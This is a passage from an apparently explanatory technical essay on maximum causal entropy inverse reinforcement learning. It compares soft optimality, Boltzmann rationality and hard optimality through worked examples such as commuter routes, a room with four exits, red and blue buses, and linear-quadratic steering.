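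3. *Gradient step.* Move the weights by a small multiple $\eta$ of the observed features minus the expected ones: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\hat\mu - \mu(\pi_\theta))$.

The driver described earlier took the motorway seven times, the river road twice and the back street once, averaging 21.1 minutes and 0.2 views per trip. With both weights at zero, the model makes the three roads equally likely, so it averages 22.7 minutes and 0.33 views per trip. Both averages are higher than the driver's, so the first update lowers both weights. The table shows this update, with $\eta = 0.1$, and the final result.

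| | Weight per minute | Weight of the view | Motorway | River road | Back street | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 22.7 |
| After one update | −0.16 | −0.01 | 48% | 30% | 22% | 22.0 |
| At convergence | −0.39 | −0.09 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 21.1 |

Dividing by 0.39 converts the result to minutes, giving a temperature of about 2.6 minutes and a value for the view of about −0.2 minutes, which is almost nothing. The single back-street trip, which under hard optimality implied that the driver places no value on time, here implies a high temperature. Someone who wastes five minutes one morning in ten must choose fairly randomly, so two trips along the river are poor evidence that the driver likes the view. If the driver had an errand on the back street that morning, the estimated temperature is too high and the view is probably worth more than estimated.

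With three roads and two features, only one set of probabilities matches the driver's feature averages, so maximising entropy doesn't change the result. If a second motorway with the same features ran beside the first, any split of the 70% between them would match. Maximum entropy would give each 35%, even if the driver had never used one of them, because the method reproduces the demonstrator's actions only as far as the features distinguish them.

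If the driver took the motorway on all ten trips, no finite weights would match this behaviour, because a softmax gives every road some probability. The weight per minute would keep falling with each update, and the policy would approach hard optimality. Ziebart and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, but note that one can also let the features match within a small tolerance. In their 2008 paper, they explained that such a tolerance is equivalent to a penalty on large weights. They also noted that the error from limited data grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

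Most of the computing time goes into the backward and forward passes, since every update involves planning over all states and actions. Heim warns that this takes a great deal of computation for large problems and is impossible for continuous ones, unless the gradient is approximated. Sampling-based and adversarial versions of the method approximate it.

### The likelihood view

The same algorithm also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Suppose that the demonstrator follows $\pi_\theta$. The logarithm of each action probability is $Q^{\text{soft}} - V^{\text{soft}}$, so the log-likelihood of a trajectory is

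$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[Q^{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\text{soft}}(s_t)\big]$$

plus a constant that depends only on the transition probabilities. Each $Q^{\text{soft}}$ is a reward plus the discounted average soft value of the next state. Averaged over many trajectories, that soft value cancels against the $-V^{\text{soft}}$ of the following step, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{soft}}(s_0)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

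The first term is the return that the demonstrator earned under the candidate reward. The second is the return that a softly optimal agent would get under the same reward, including its entropy bonus. Because the second term is subtracted from the first, changing the reward in a way that raises both equally doesn't improve its fit to the demonstrations.

For a linear reward, the gradient of the first term is $\hat\mu$. The gradient of the soft value is $\mu(\pi_\theta)$, because $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for $\theta$ and small changes to it therefore have no first-order effect on the soft value. So the gradient of the likelihood is $\hat\mu - \mu(\pi_\theta)$, the same as in the algorithm above.

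Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation is exact only if the recorded transitions occur as often as the transition probabilities imply, which is approximately true for large data sets. They also note that if $\gamma$ is below 1, the formula gives a discounted likelihood in which later actions count for less. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that, for linear rewards, maximum likelihood is the dual of the maximum entropy problem and the two have the same optimal value. The likelihood is also concave, so any point where its gradient is zero is a best estimate.

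Likelihood makes sense for any reward with adjustable parameters, so the reward no longer has to be linear. The gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to train neural networks as reward functions. The planning steps stay the same. The update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the model predicts, and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often.

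Representing the reward with a neural network removes the need to choose features in advance, but it leaves no fixed list of features to match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation no longer applies. The likelihood may also have several local peaks. Gleave and Toyer nevertheless report that nonlinear rewards appear to work well in practice.

### Is the problem convex?

The maximum causal entropy problem is convex in some variables but in general not in others, so Ziebart and colleagues are correct to call it convex, and Gleave and Toyer are also correct that in general it is not. When a problem is convex, a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is best only locally.

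Gleave and Toyer optimise over the probability of each action at each step. Suppose drivers can reach a scenic lane only by turning left at two junctions in a row, and the only feature counts visits to the lane. A driver who turns left with probability $p$ at the first junction and $q$ at the second reaches the lane with probability $pq$. If the demonstrator goes there on a quarter of trips, then a policy with $p = 1$ and $q = 1/4$ matches the demonstrator's feature count, and so does one with $p = 1/4$ and $q = 1$. Halfway between these policies, both probabilities are 5/8 and the driver reaches the lane on 39% of trips, which doesn't match. The problem is therefore not convex in these probabilities, because in a convex problem every point between two permitted solutions is also permitted.

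Ziebart and colleagues instead use the probability of a whole sequence of actions as the variable, with each action depending only on the states so far. In the example, the variable is $x = pq$ and the constraint is $x = 1/4$. Expected features are linear in these variables and the causal entropy is concave, so the problem is convex.

Writing the problem in terms of occupancy measures also makes it convex. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024), which extends the method to large populations of agents, shows this and also shows that the matching constraint is not convex in the policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one on reachable states, so a solution in either form can be converted to the other.

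The choice of variables makes little difference to the search for reward weights. For any fixed policy, $\Lambda$ is linear in $\theta$, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so the dual $g(\theta)$ is convex however we write the policy. The convex reformulation is still useful because it shows that solving the dual also solves the original problem.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) describes most formulations since Ng and Russell's as nonconvex, including maximum entropy. For maximum entropy, this is correct when the reward is a neural network but not when it is linear, because the problem is then convex.

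### Why the 2008 method favours risky actions

The 2008 version of the method assigned probabilities to whole paths. When every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its return, and the soft Bellman policy produces the same distribution. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied by the transition probabilities:

$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; e^{R(\tau)} \prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

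where $R(\tau)$ is the return of path $\tau$. They presented this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. The formula makes lucky outcomes more probable because they are rewarding, which no real policy can do.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test problems for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, includes a case called RiskyPath. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path, or take a risky action that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$. The risky path has half that weight, 1.36, when it reaches the goal, and almost none when it doesn't. The 2008 formula therefore gives the risky action a probability of 1.36/4.08, or one third. In the causal model, the risky action is worth −49.5 on average, against 1 for the safe path, so its probability is about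 $10^{-22}$.

Under the 2008 formula, making the bad state worse hardly changes the probability of the risky action, because the unlucky path already has almost no weight. No combination of rewards for the goal and the bad state brings that probability below one third, so the formula cannot match a demonstrator who takes the risk once in a hundred attempts. The causal model matches that frequency exactly if the goal is worth 9.2 more than the bad state, in units of the temperature. Gleave and Toyer point out that with heavy enough discounting, the 2008 formula even makes the risky action more likely than the safe one, because the safe path takes longer. With these rewards, that requires a discount factor below about 0.3.

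The error is easiest to see in the recursion. The 2008 formula implies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')},$$

with a soft maximum over next states where the causal model has an average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this soft maximum exceeds the true average, by Jensen's inequality. In RiskyPath it values the risky action at 0.31 instead of −49.5. Gleave and Toyer interpret the formula as letting the agent pay a fee, here $\log 2$, to choose the lucky outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same bias in methods that treat planning as a problem of statistical inference, and removes it by requiring the solution to keep the true transition probabilities.

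*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) later derived the 2008 formula rigorously. Among all distributions over paths that match the features, the formula gives the one closest to the environment's own dynamics, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But even the closest distribution can change the odds of chance events, so the derivation does not remove the bias. The paper also found that the published algorithms only approximated the gradient, and that calculating it exactly improved the learned rewards.

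### The pursuit-evasion comparison

Ziebart and colleagues tested the two treatments of randomness in 2010, in a simulated game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents take turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, which is the probability that an attempted move succeeds, and a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. The game continues after one agent catches another. An evader may even help its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer leaves the evader alone.

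The researchers drew mobilities and utilities at random for six versions of the game. To generate the demonstrations, they computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons, then had each agent pick a horizon at random and take an action from the corresponding policy. For each version they recorded six trajectories of 40 steps, five for training and one for testing. They gave the models the mobilities, but the models had to learn the utilities.

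The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the model with the 2008 treatment of randomness. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions the agents took.

Suppose that an agent with a mobility of 0.2 attempts a move that would be worth 3 more than staying put. The average gain is 0.6, but the 2008 treatment uses the soft maximum over outcomes, which is 1.57. It therefore overestimates how attractive such moves are to agents with low mobility.

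The demonstrators were not softly optimal, so the causal model did not predict actions better simply because the data matched its assumptions. However, the test used only one test trajectory per version. Learning was harder than in the single-agent case because each agent's best policy depends on the others' unknown policies. The researchers updated one agent at a time and accepted that the result might not be the best available. The comparison supports the causal treatment of randomness, but it measured only how well the models predicted actions, not how accurately either recovered the utilities.

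## When do soft and hard optimality disagree about the same behaviour?

The two models differ most when one action leaves the demonstrator with more choices than another. A softly optimal demonstrator earns an entropy bonus at every later decision, so it may prefer an action that leads to several mediocre options over one that leads to a single better option. A perfectly optimal demonstrator would take the second action, because it compares actions only by the best option each leads to.

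### A room with four exits

Suppose action A leads to a single outcome worth 1, while action B leads to a room with four exits, each worth 0.5. There is no discounting, and the temperature is 1.

Under hard optimality, B is worth 0.5, so the demonstrator never chooses it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also values B at 0.5, but chooses it with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{1} + e^{0.5}} = 0.38.$$

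A softly optimal demonstrator values the room at $\log(4e^{0.5}) = 0.5 + \log 4 = 1.89$, and chooses B with probability

$$\frac{e^{1.89}}{e^{1} + e^{1.89}} = 0.71.$$

So the softly optimal demonstrator usually takes B, which the perfectly optimal one never takes. This policy scores higher by the softly optimal demonstrator's own standard, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Always choosing A would earn a reward of 1 and no bonus. Choosing B 71% of the time earns an average reward of 0.646 and a bonus of 1.585, for a total of 2.231. More than half of that bonus comes from the choice among the four exits.

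We can get the same probability by counting the final outcomes. Soft optimality treats this problem as one choice among five outcomes, A and B's four exits. Each exit is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ times as likely as A, so the odds in favour of B are $4e^{-0.5}$ to 1, or about 2.43 to 1.

### Inferring the reward from the same choices

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the rewards, and sees the demonstrator choose B 71% of the time and use the four exits equally often. The observer would infer different rewards under each model.

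| Behavioural model | What the observer infers |
|---|---|
| Soft optimality | A is better than each exit by 0.5 |
| Boltzmann rationality | Each exit is better than A by 0.89 |
| Exact hard optimality | A and the exits are equally good |

Under soft optimality, the number of exits explains most visits to the room. Under Boltzmann rationality, the number of exits has no effect, so only a higher reward can explain the visits. Under hard optimality, a demonstrator who uses both A and B must be indifferent between them.

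If $p$ is the observed share of B, the inferred advantage of A is $\log 4 - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under soft optimality and $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under Boltzmann rationality. Boltzmann rationality therefore ranks the exits above A when B's share is above 50%, while soft optimality does so only when it is above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the two models rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

All three inferences fit the observed choices exactly, so more recordings of the same situation cannot distinguish between them, but changing the room could. If someone locks three of the exits, the soft model with its inferred reward predicts that B's share will fall from 71% to 38%, while the Boltzmann model predicts no change. Hard optimality makes no prediction, because an indifferent demonstrator may choose with any probabilities.

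Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) suggest a similar test for models of this kind in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*. The observer finds two options that a person picks equally often, then offers a choice between having both available later and having only one. A softly optimal person chooses the pair two-thirds of the time, if we ignore discounting. Someone who gets no benefit from the second option chooses the pair half the time.

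### What the temperature changes

With temperature $\alpha$, the soft value of the room is $0.5 + \alpha \log 4$. This exceeds 1 only if $\alpha$ is above $0.5/\log 4$, or about 0.36. Below that, the softly optimal demonstrator also favours A.

| Temperature | B under Boltzmann rationality | B under soft optimality | Average reward under soft optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 0.99 |
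| 0.2 | 8% | 25% | 0.88 |
| 0.36 | 20% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 38% | 71% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 49% | 79% | 0.60 |

At very high temperatures the rewards stop mattering. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator then picks A and B equally often, but the softly optimal one picks B 80% of the time, because this makes all five outcomes equally likely, which maximises entropy.

At low temperatures both models approach hard optimality. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the standard bounds on the soft value:

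$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\le\; V^{\text{soft}}(s) \;\le\; \max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \log |\mathcal{A}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The room reaches the upper bound because its exits are equally good. Over a whole problem, the softly optimal policy loses at most $\alpha \log|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$ of the return that an optimal policy would earn. A temperature that looks small may therefore still matter in a long problem. With four actions per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a temperature of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1.39.

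Lowering the temperature never reduces the average return. If the optimal policy at the lower temperature had a lower average return than the optimal policy at the higher temperature, it would need more entropy to make up the difference. But that extra entropy would add even more to the objective at the higher temperature, so the higher-temperature policy could not have been optimal.

The zero-temperature limit also depends on ties. If each exit were worth 1, the same as A, the softly optimal demonstrator would choose B 80% of the time at every temperature. The Boltzmann-rational one would choose it half the time, and hard optimality would allow any split between A and B. As the temperature goes to zero, the softly optimal policy converges to the optimal policy with the most entropy.

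The inferences from the 71% share still conflict if we assume a low temperature. The inferred rewards scale with the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.1 we infer under soft optimality that A is better by 0.05, and under Boltzmann rationality that each exit is better by 0.09. As the temperature falls, both differences shrink towards zero, the value under hard optimality, but they keep their opposite signs.

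Pitis also describes a case with one state and two actions in which the hard problem has a finite solution but the soft one does not. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of all later rewards. The risky action gives a reward of -25 and doubles that weight, as an investment might. Under hard optimality, always playing safe is optimal and has a value of 20. Above a temperature of about 2.6, the entropy bonus raises the future value enough that doubling it outweighs the loss of 25, and the soft value grows without limit. This requires an action with a discount factor above 1, which most inverse reinforcement learning rules out.

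### Red buses and blue buses

The room example shows a weakness that economists have discussed since Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960. Bierlaire gives the usual version in *Nested logit models*. Commuters can either drive or take a bus, and the two journeys take equally long. A softmax over the two options, which economists call a logit model, predicts that half of the commuters drive. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, and the modeller lists them as separate options, the predicted share of drivers falls to a third, although nobody's journey has changed.

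The cause is a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. Before the split, commuters chose the car and the bus equally often. The model must therefore keep the car and the blue bus equally likely and make the red bus just as likely, so each has a probability of one third.

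An observer who infers rewards makes the opposite error. Suppose half of the commuters drive and a quarter take each colour of bus. If the model has one bus option, the observer infers that the car and the bus are equally good, but if it has two, the observer infers that each bus is worse than the car by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ times the temperature. The inferred reward thus depends on how finely the modeller divides the actions.

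It isn't always obvious which options are duplicates. *LESS is More* (2020) raises this problem for robots that infer rewards from human movements, where the options are whole trajectories and many may be nearly identical. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax gives those ten a combined 91% of the probability.

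In road networks, the duplicates are overlapping routes. Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, discuss a network like the earlier three-route example. Soft optimality predicts an equal split between the routes, which they call unrealistic because the two forked routes share most of their length. They prefer to give the undivided road half the traffic, as Boltzmann rationality does.

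But Boltzmann rationality avoids the problem only when the duplicates appear at a later decision. If the demonstrator faced A and all four exits at once, Boltzmann rationality would give the exits a combined probability of 71%, the same as soft optimality. Putting the exits behind a door lowers this to 38%, even if walking through the door does not change the reward. Soft optimality gives 71% in both arrangements. Only hard optimality is unaffected by both the duplicates and the door.

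One remedy is the *nested logit* model, which groups similar options and uses a lower temperature within each group than between groups. With a temperature of 0.5 inside the room and 1 outside it, the bonus for the exits halves and B's probability falls to 55%. The observer has to decide which options belong together. If the exits are equally good, the observer can't infer the temperature inside the room from the choices among them, because the demonstrator uses each a quarter of the time at any temperature.

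Fudenberg and Strzalecki instead subtract a penalty for the number of options. At a temperature of 1, the value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \kappa \log |\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of actions available there and $\kappa$ measures what they call choice aversion. Setting $\kappa$ to 0 gives soft optimality. Setting it to 1 removes the whole bonus for exact duplicates, so the room is worth 0.5 again and B's probability is 38%. In that case the demonstrator no longer gains from randomising. It can choose uniformly at no cost, and pays for the attention needed to favour better options.

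### Do people value having more options?

The defence of soft optimality is that wanting to keep options open can be realistic. Economists call this a preference for flexibility and trace the formal model to David Kreps in 1979. *Closure operators* (2022) explains it with two people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Alice knows what she will want, so she cares only about the best item on each menu. Bob isn't sure which of two items he will want, so he strictly prefers a menu with both to a menu with only one.

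On this view, whether the bonus is justified depends on where the exits lead. A room with exits to four restaurants may well be worth more than any one of them if the demonstrator will know only on the night which kind of food appeals. The bonus is spurious if the exits lead to four identical vending machines, because the demonstrator has nothing left to find out. The log-sum-exp formula gives the same bonus in both cases.

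Pitis makes a more general argument for the bonus, and concludes that the choice between soft and hard optimality depends on whether an agent values its own ability to choose. Pitis distinguishes chance, where the environment imposes an outcome, from choice, where the agent can still change its mind. Chance outcomes are valued at their ordinary average. At choices, Pitis requires that better actions be more likely, that improving an option never lower the value of the whole set of options, and that the ratio between two actions' probabilities depend only on the difference in their values. Finally, an action's probability must depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Together these conditions imply the soft Bellman equations. In the room, for example, removing one exit lowers the value by $\log 4 - \log 3 = 0.29$, so the probability of taking that exit is $1 - e^{-0.29}$,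 or 25%.

The conclusion follows if an agent should satisfy the conditions, which Pitis presents as rules for designing agents. They are therefore not evidence about how people behave, and Pitis acknowledges that the last one is a strong assumption. The ratio condition also reintroduces the red bus/blue bus problem, and Pitis advises against the softmax when many actions are near-duplicates.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to one that also includes several awful options, since choosing takes effort and people make mistakes. Soft optimality cannot represent this preference, because adding an option always raises the soft value, however bad the option is.

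*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses a variant of Boltzmann rationality that can represent it. The demonstrator evaluates each action by the return it will actually get, including the losses from its own later mistakes. The table compares the value of three versions of the room at a temperature of 1.

| Exits in the room | Best exit (hard optimality, ordinary Boltzmann) | Soft value | Choice aversion with κ = 1 | Average, allowing for later mistakes |
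|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worth 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four worth 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One worth 0.5, one worth −1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Adding the bad exit makes the room more attractive under soft optimality and less attractive in the last two columns. If a demonstrator avoids the room after the bad exit is opened, there is good reason to doubt the soft model.

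Soft optimality also predicts, oddly, that people prefer to decide early. Suppose someone will start one of two equally good jobs in ten years, and can choose between them either next year or at the last moment. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year and a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus for choosing is worth 0.62 now if the choice comes next year and 0.24 if it comes in ten years. A softly optimal person therefore decides early with a probability of 59%. Someone who wanted to keep options open would wait. The two differ because the entropy bonus rewards the act of choosing, which only sometimes coincides with the value of flexibility. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that the preference for early decisions holds generally when $\kappa$ is zero, and that it reverses when $\kappa$ is 1 or more.

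Knies and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from the GPS records of 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, a Swedish city whose network has 7,459 road links. The estimate was about 0.2 when the only other features were travel time and a constant penalty per link. At that value, a demonstrator would choose B in our example 65% of the time, which is much closer to the probability under soft optimality than to the 38% without a bonus. When they added Link Size, an existing correction for overlapping routes, the estimate rose to about 0.6, which would make A and B almost equally likely.

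I would not read much into the exact figures, though the drivers do seem to respond to more than the best available route.

The penalty barely improves the fit on its own, while Link Size improves it a lot. The model with both corrections fits slightly worse than the model with only Link Size, which should not happen if the estimation found the best parameters. Knies and colleagues also left out turn angles, which earlier studies of the same trips included, so some of the apparent dislike of choices may be a dislike of awkward junctions.

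### Linear dynamics with quadratic costs

In all these examples, the models disagree because the entropy bonus is larger in some states than in others. If the bonus is the same in every state, it cannot make one action more attractive than another. The bonus is the same everywhere in the linear-quadratic problem, a standard model in control engineering. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, possibly with random disturbances, and the costs are quadratic in the state and action.

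With one state variable $x$ and one action $u$, the soft action value has the form

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(x,u) = -m\,(u + kx)^2 + \text{terms without } u,$$

where $m$ and $k$ do not depend on $x$. The best action is $-kx$. The softmax of a quadratic function is a bell curve, so the softly optimal demonstrator takes the best action plus Gaussian noise with variance $\alpha/(2m)$. The soft value exceeds the value of the best action by $\frac{\alpha}{2}\log\frac{\pi\alpha}{m}$, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. Since this bonus does not depend on $x$, no state is like the room with four exits. Boltzmann rationality gives exactly the same policy, because its action values differ from the soft ones only by a constant.

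In linear-quadratic control, the temperature has no effect on the soft-optimal controller's average response to each state. It only scales the noise added to that response. The noise vanishes as the temperature goes to zero, leaving the ordinary optimal controller. *Maximum Entropy Optimal Density Control of Discrete-time Linear Systems and Schrödinger Bridges* (Ito and Kashima, 2022) proves this for systems with any number of variables, no disturbances and a fixed number of steps. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Zhu, Gao and Li, 2026) proves it for discounted problems with random disturbances and no final step.

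A one-step example shows what an observer can learn. Suppose that a car is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane and the driver shifts it by $u$ metres. The cost is $q(x+u)^2 + ru^2$, where $q$ is the weight on being off centre and $r$ the weight on steering. Collecting the terms in $u$ gives $m = q + r$ and $k = q/(q+r)$, so

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(-\frac{q}{q+r}\,x,\; \frac{\alpha}{2(q+r)}\right).$$

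If the driver corrects 80% of the error on average, then $q/(q+r) = 0.8$, so $q$ is four times $r$. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, their variance is 0.01, and at a temperature of 1 the weights must add up to 50. That gives $q = 40$ and $r = 10$. If the standard deviation were 0.2 metres, the weights would be $q = 10$ and $r = 2.5$. The average response determines the ratio of the weights, and the variance determines their scale relative to the temperature.

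A perfectly optimal driver who always corrected exactly 80% of the error would reveal the same four-to-one ratio, but not the scale. An observer who assumes the wrong temperature, or attributes sensor noise to the driver, gets the scale wrong but can still recover the ratio, which is enough to work out the best correction.

Soft and hard optimality agree about the average action, but taken literally, hard optimality cannot explain a driver who makes different corrections from the same position, because any positive weights make only one correction optimal. Ziebart and colleagues showed the practical effect in 2010 using a controller that was optimal for hovering in a linearised helicopter simulator. They added noise to its actions and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning learned a cost function whose optimal controller did poorly under the true costs, since no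 cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the costs learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations. The test suited maximum causal entropy because the noisy controller closely resembled a softly optimal demonstrator.

The agreement also depends on the action having no limits. If the steering can turn only so far and the best correction lies at that limit, the driver can err on one side only. The distribution of actions is then half of a bell curve, and the entropy bonus falls by $\alpha \log 2$. A softly optimal driver who plans ahead would avoid such positions partly to keep the bonus, but an observer who assumed hard optimality would attribute all of that caution to the costs.

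## Why might a demonstrator's choices look soft?

Researchers justify the softmax in three ways, which imply different things about the demonstrator. The softmax may only be a good way to predict someone whose motives are unknown. The demonstrator may be perfectly optimal but respond to things the observer can't see. Or the demonstrator may make mistakes because of limited time and attention.

### A rule for making predictions

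The maximum entropy derivation is justified by a result about *log loss*, a standard penalty for forecasts, and doesn't depend on any psychology. If a forecast gave probability $p$ to what happened, the loss is $-\log p$, which is 0.1 for a forecast of 90% and 2.3 for one of 10%. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) generalises an older finding that the distribution with the highest entropy has the lowest worst-case expected log loss. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions.

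We can think of the result as a game. A forecaster commits to a policy $\pi_\theta$ as a prediction. An opponent then picks the demonstrator's real policy $\tilde\pi$, which can be any policy with the observed feature expectations $\hat\mu$, and tries to make the forecast as bad as possible. If the forecaster has chosen the maximum causal entropy policy, then $-\log \pi_\theta = V^{\text{soft}} - Q^{\text{soft}}$. Along a trajectory the soft values cancel, as they did in the likelihood, which leaves

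$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{soft}}(s_0)\big] - \theta \cdot \hat\mu.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\tilde\pi$, so the loss is the same whatever the opponent chooses. Any other forecast would have a higher loss against a demonstrator who followed $\pi_\theta$, because the best forecast of a random choice is its true distribution. So no other forecast has a lower worst-case loss.

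In the earlier example of two identical motorways that together carry 70% of a driver's trips, maximum entropy gives each 35%. If the driver really uses only one, the average loss is 1.29 per trip, whichever one it is. A forecaster who guessed 60% for the first and 10% for the second would have an average loss of 0.91 if the driver used only the first, and 2.16 if the driver used only the second.

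The guarantee covers predictions in the environment where the observer measured the features. It does not imply that the weights $\theta$ describe what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the driver picks a road each morning by drawing from a hat that holds seven cards for the motorway, two for the river road and one for the back street. The forecast is just as accurate, and the estimated weight on a minute is still −0.39, though this driver may not care about time at all. Ziebart and colleagues advise interpreting the utilities in their model as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

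### Factors that the observer cannot see

Economists usually assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and knows more than the observer. A physician, for example, can see how ill a patient looks, while a researcher has only the chart. Two patients with identical charts may get different treatments, and each treatment may be the best one for that patient. Rawat and Rust point out that the model could not explain why people in the same observed state choose differently without some such hidden factor.

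In Rust's 1987 dynamic discrete choice model, the reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where the observer never sees $\varepsilon(a)$, called a *shock*. The demonstrator sees the shocks for the current decision before choosing, but not those for later decisions. The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and they follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail:

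$$P(\varepsilon(a) \le x) = \exp\big(-e^{-(x+c)}\big), \qquad c \approx 0.577.$$

The constant $c$ makes the average shock zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows step by step how the softmax follows. Let $Q(a)$ be the visible reward for an action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The demonstrator picks the action with the highest total, $Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The highest total is below $x$ only if all the totals are, so we multiply their probabilities:

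$$P\Big(\max_a\,[Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)] \le x\Big) = \prod_a \exp\big(-e^{Q(a)-x-c}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-x-c}\sum_a e^{Q(a)}\Big).$$

This is the same Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. The best action is therefore worth $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$ on average, which is the soft value. To find how often action $a$ is best, we take the probability density of its total at $x$, multiply by the probability that every other total is lower, and integrate:

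$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int e^{Q(a)-x-c}\,\exp\Big(-e^{-x-c}\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}.$$

The shocks are new at each step, so the average value of the next state is again its soft value, and $Q$ satisfies the soft Bellman equations. Multiplying the shocks by $\alpha$ gives a temperature of $\alpha$.

In this model, the entropy bonus is a real reward that the observer can't see. When the demonstrator chooses action $a$, that action's shock averages $-\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$. This is large for a rarely chosen action because only a large shock could have made it the best one. Averaged over all actions, it is $\alpha$ times the entropy. With a temperature of about 2.6 minutes, the driver who takes the back street one morning in ten has a hidden reason on those mornings, perhaps an errand, worth about 6 minutes on average.

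Hidden factors also explain why the room with four exits should get its bonus only if the exits differ. The largest of four independent shocks averages $\log 4$, which is the bonus. Four identical vending machines, however, should share a single shock, which averages zero, so offering four of them should add no bonus.

Rawat and Rust call the assumptions that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time restrictive, and say researchers adopt them largely for ease of computation. Normally distributed shocks, which are at least as natural, give no simple formula. Independence over time is often implausible, since a physician who can see that a patient is frail today will probably see the same next month. Hidden factors can make an optimal demonstrator look random, but they produce the exact softmax only under convenient assumptions like these.

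Boltzmann rationality fits this account less well. Rawat and Rust point out that it applies the softmax to action values that leave out future shocks. A demonstrator like this would respond to current hidden factors but plan as if there would be none in the future. Rawat and Rust conclude that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses this model, treats random choices as errors.

### Limited time and attention

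Finding the best action takes effort, which may not be worth it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that must choose which way to flee from a predator. If it compared every possible path, the predator would probably catch it first.

They model a decision as a change from a default distribution over actions, $p_0$, to a final one, $p$. Their cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities. Narrowing them down in two stages costs the same as doing it in one, and reaching a less likely outcome costs more. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so settling on an outcome with default probability $q$ costs $-\alpha\log q$. There is a parallel in physics, where compressing a gas to a fraction $q$ of its volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to $-\log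 q$. If $U(a)$ is the utility of an action, the demonstrator maximises

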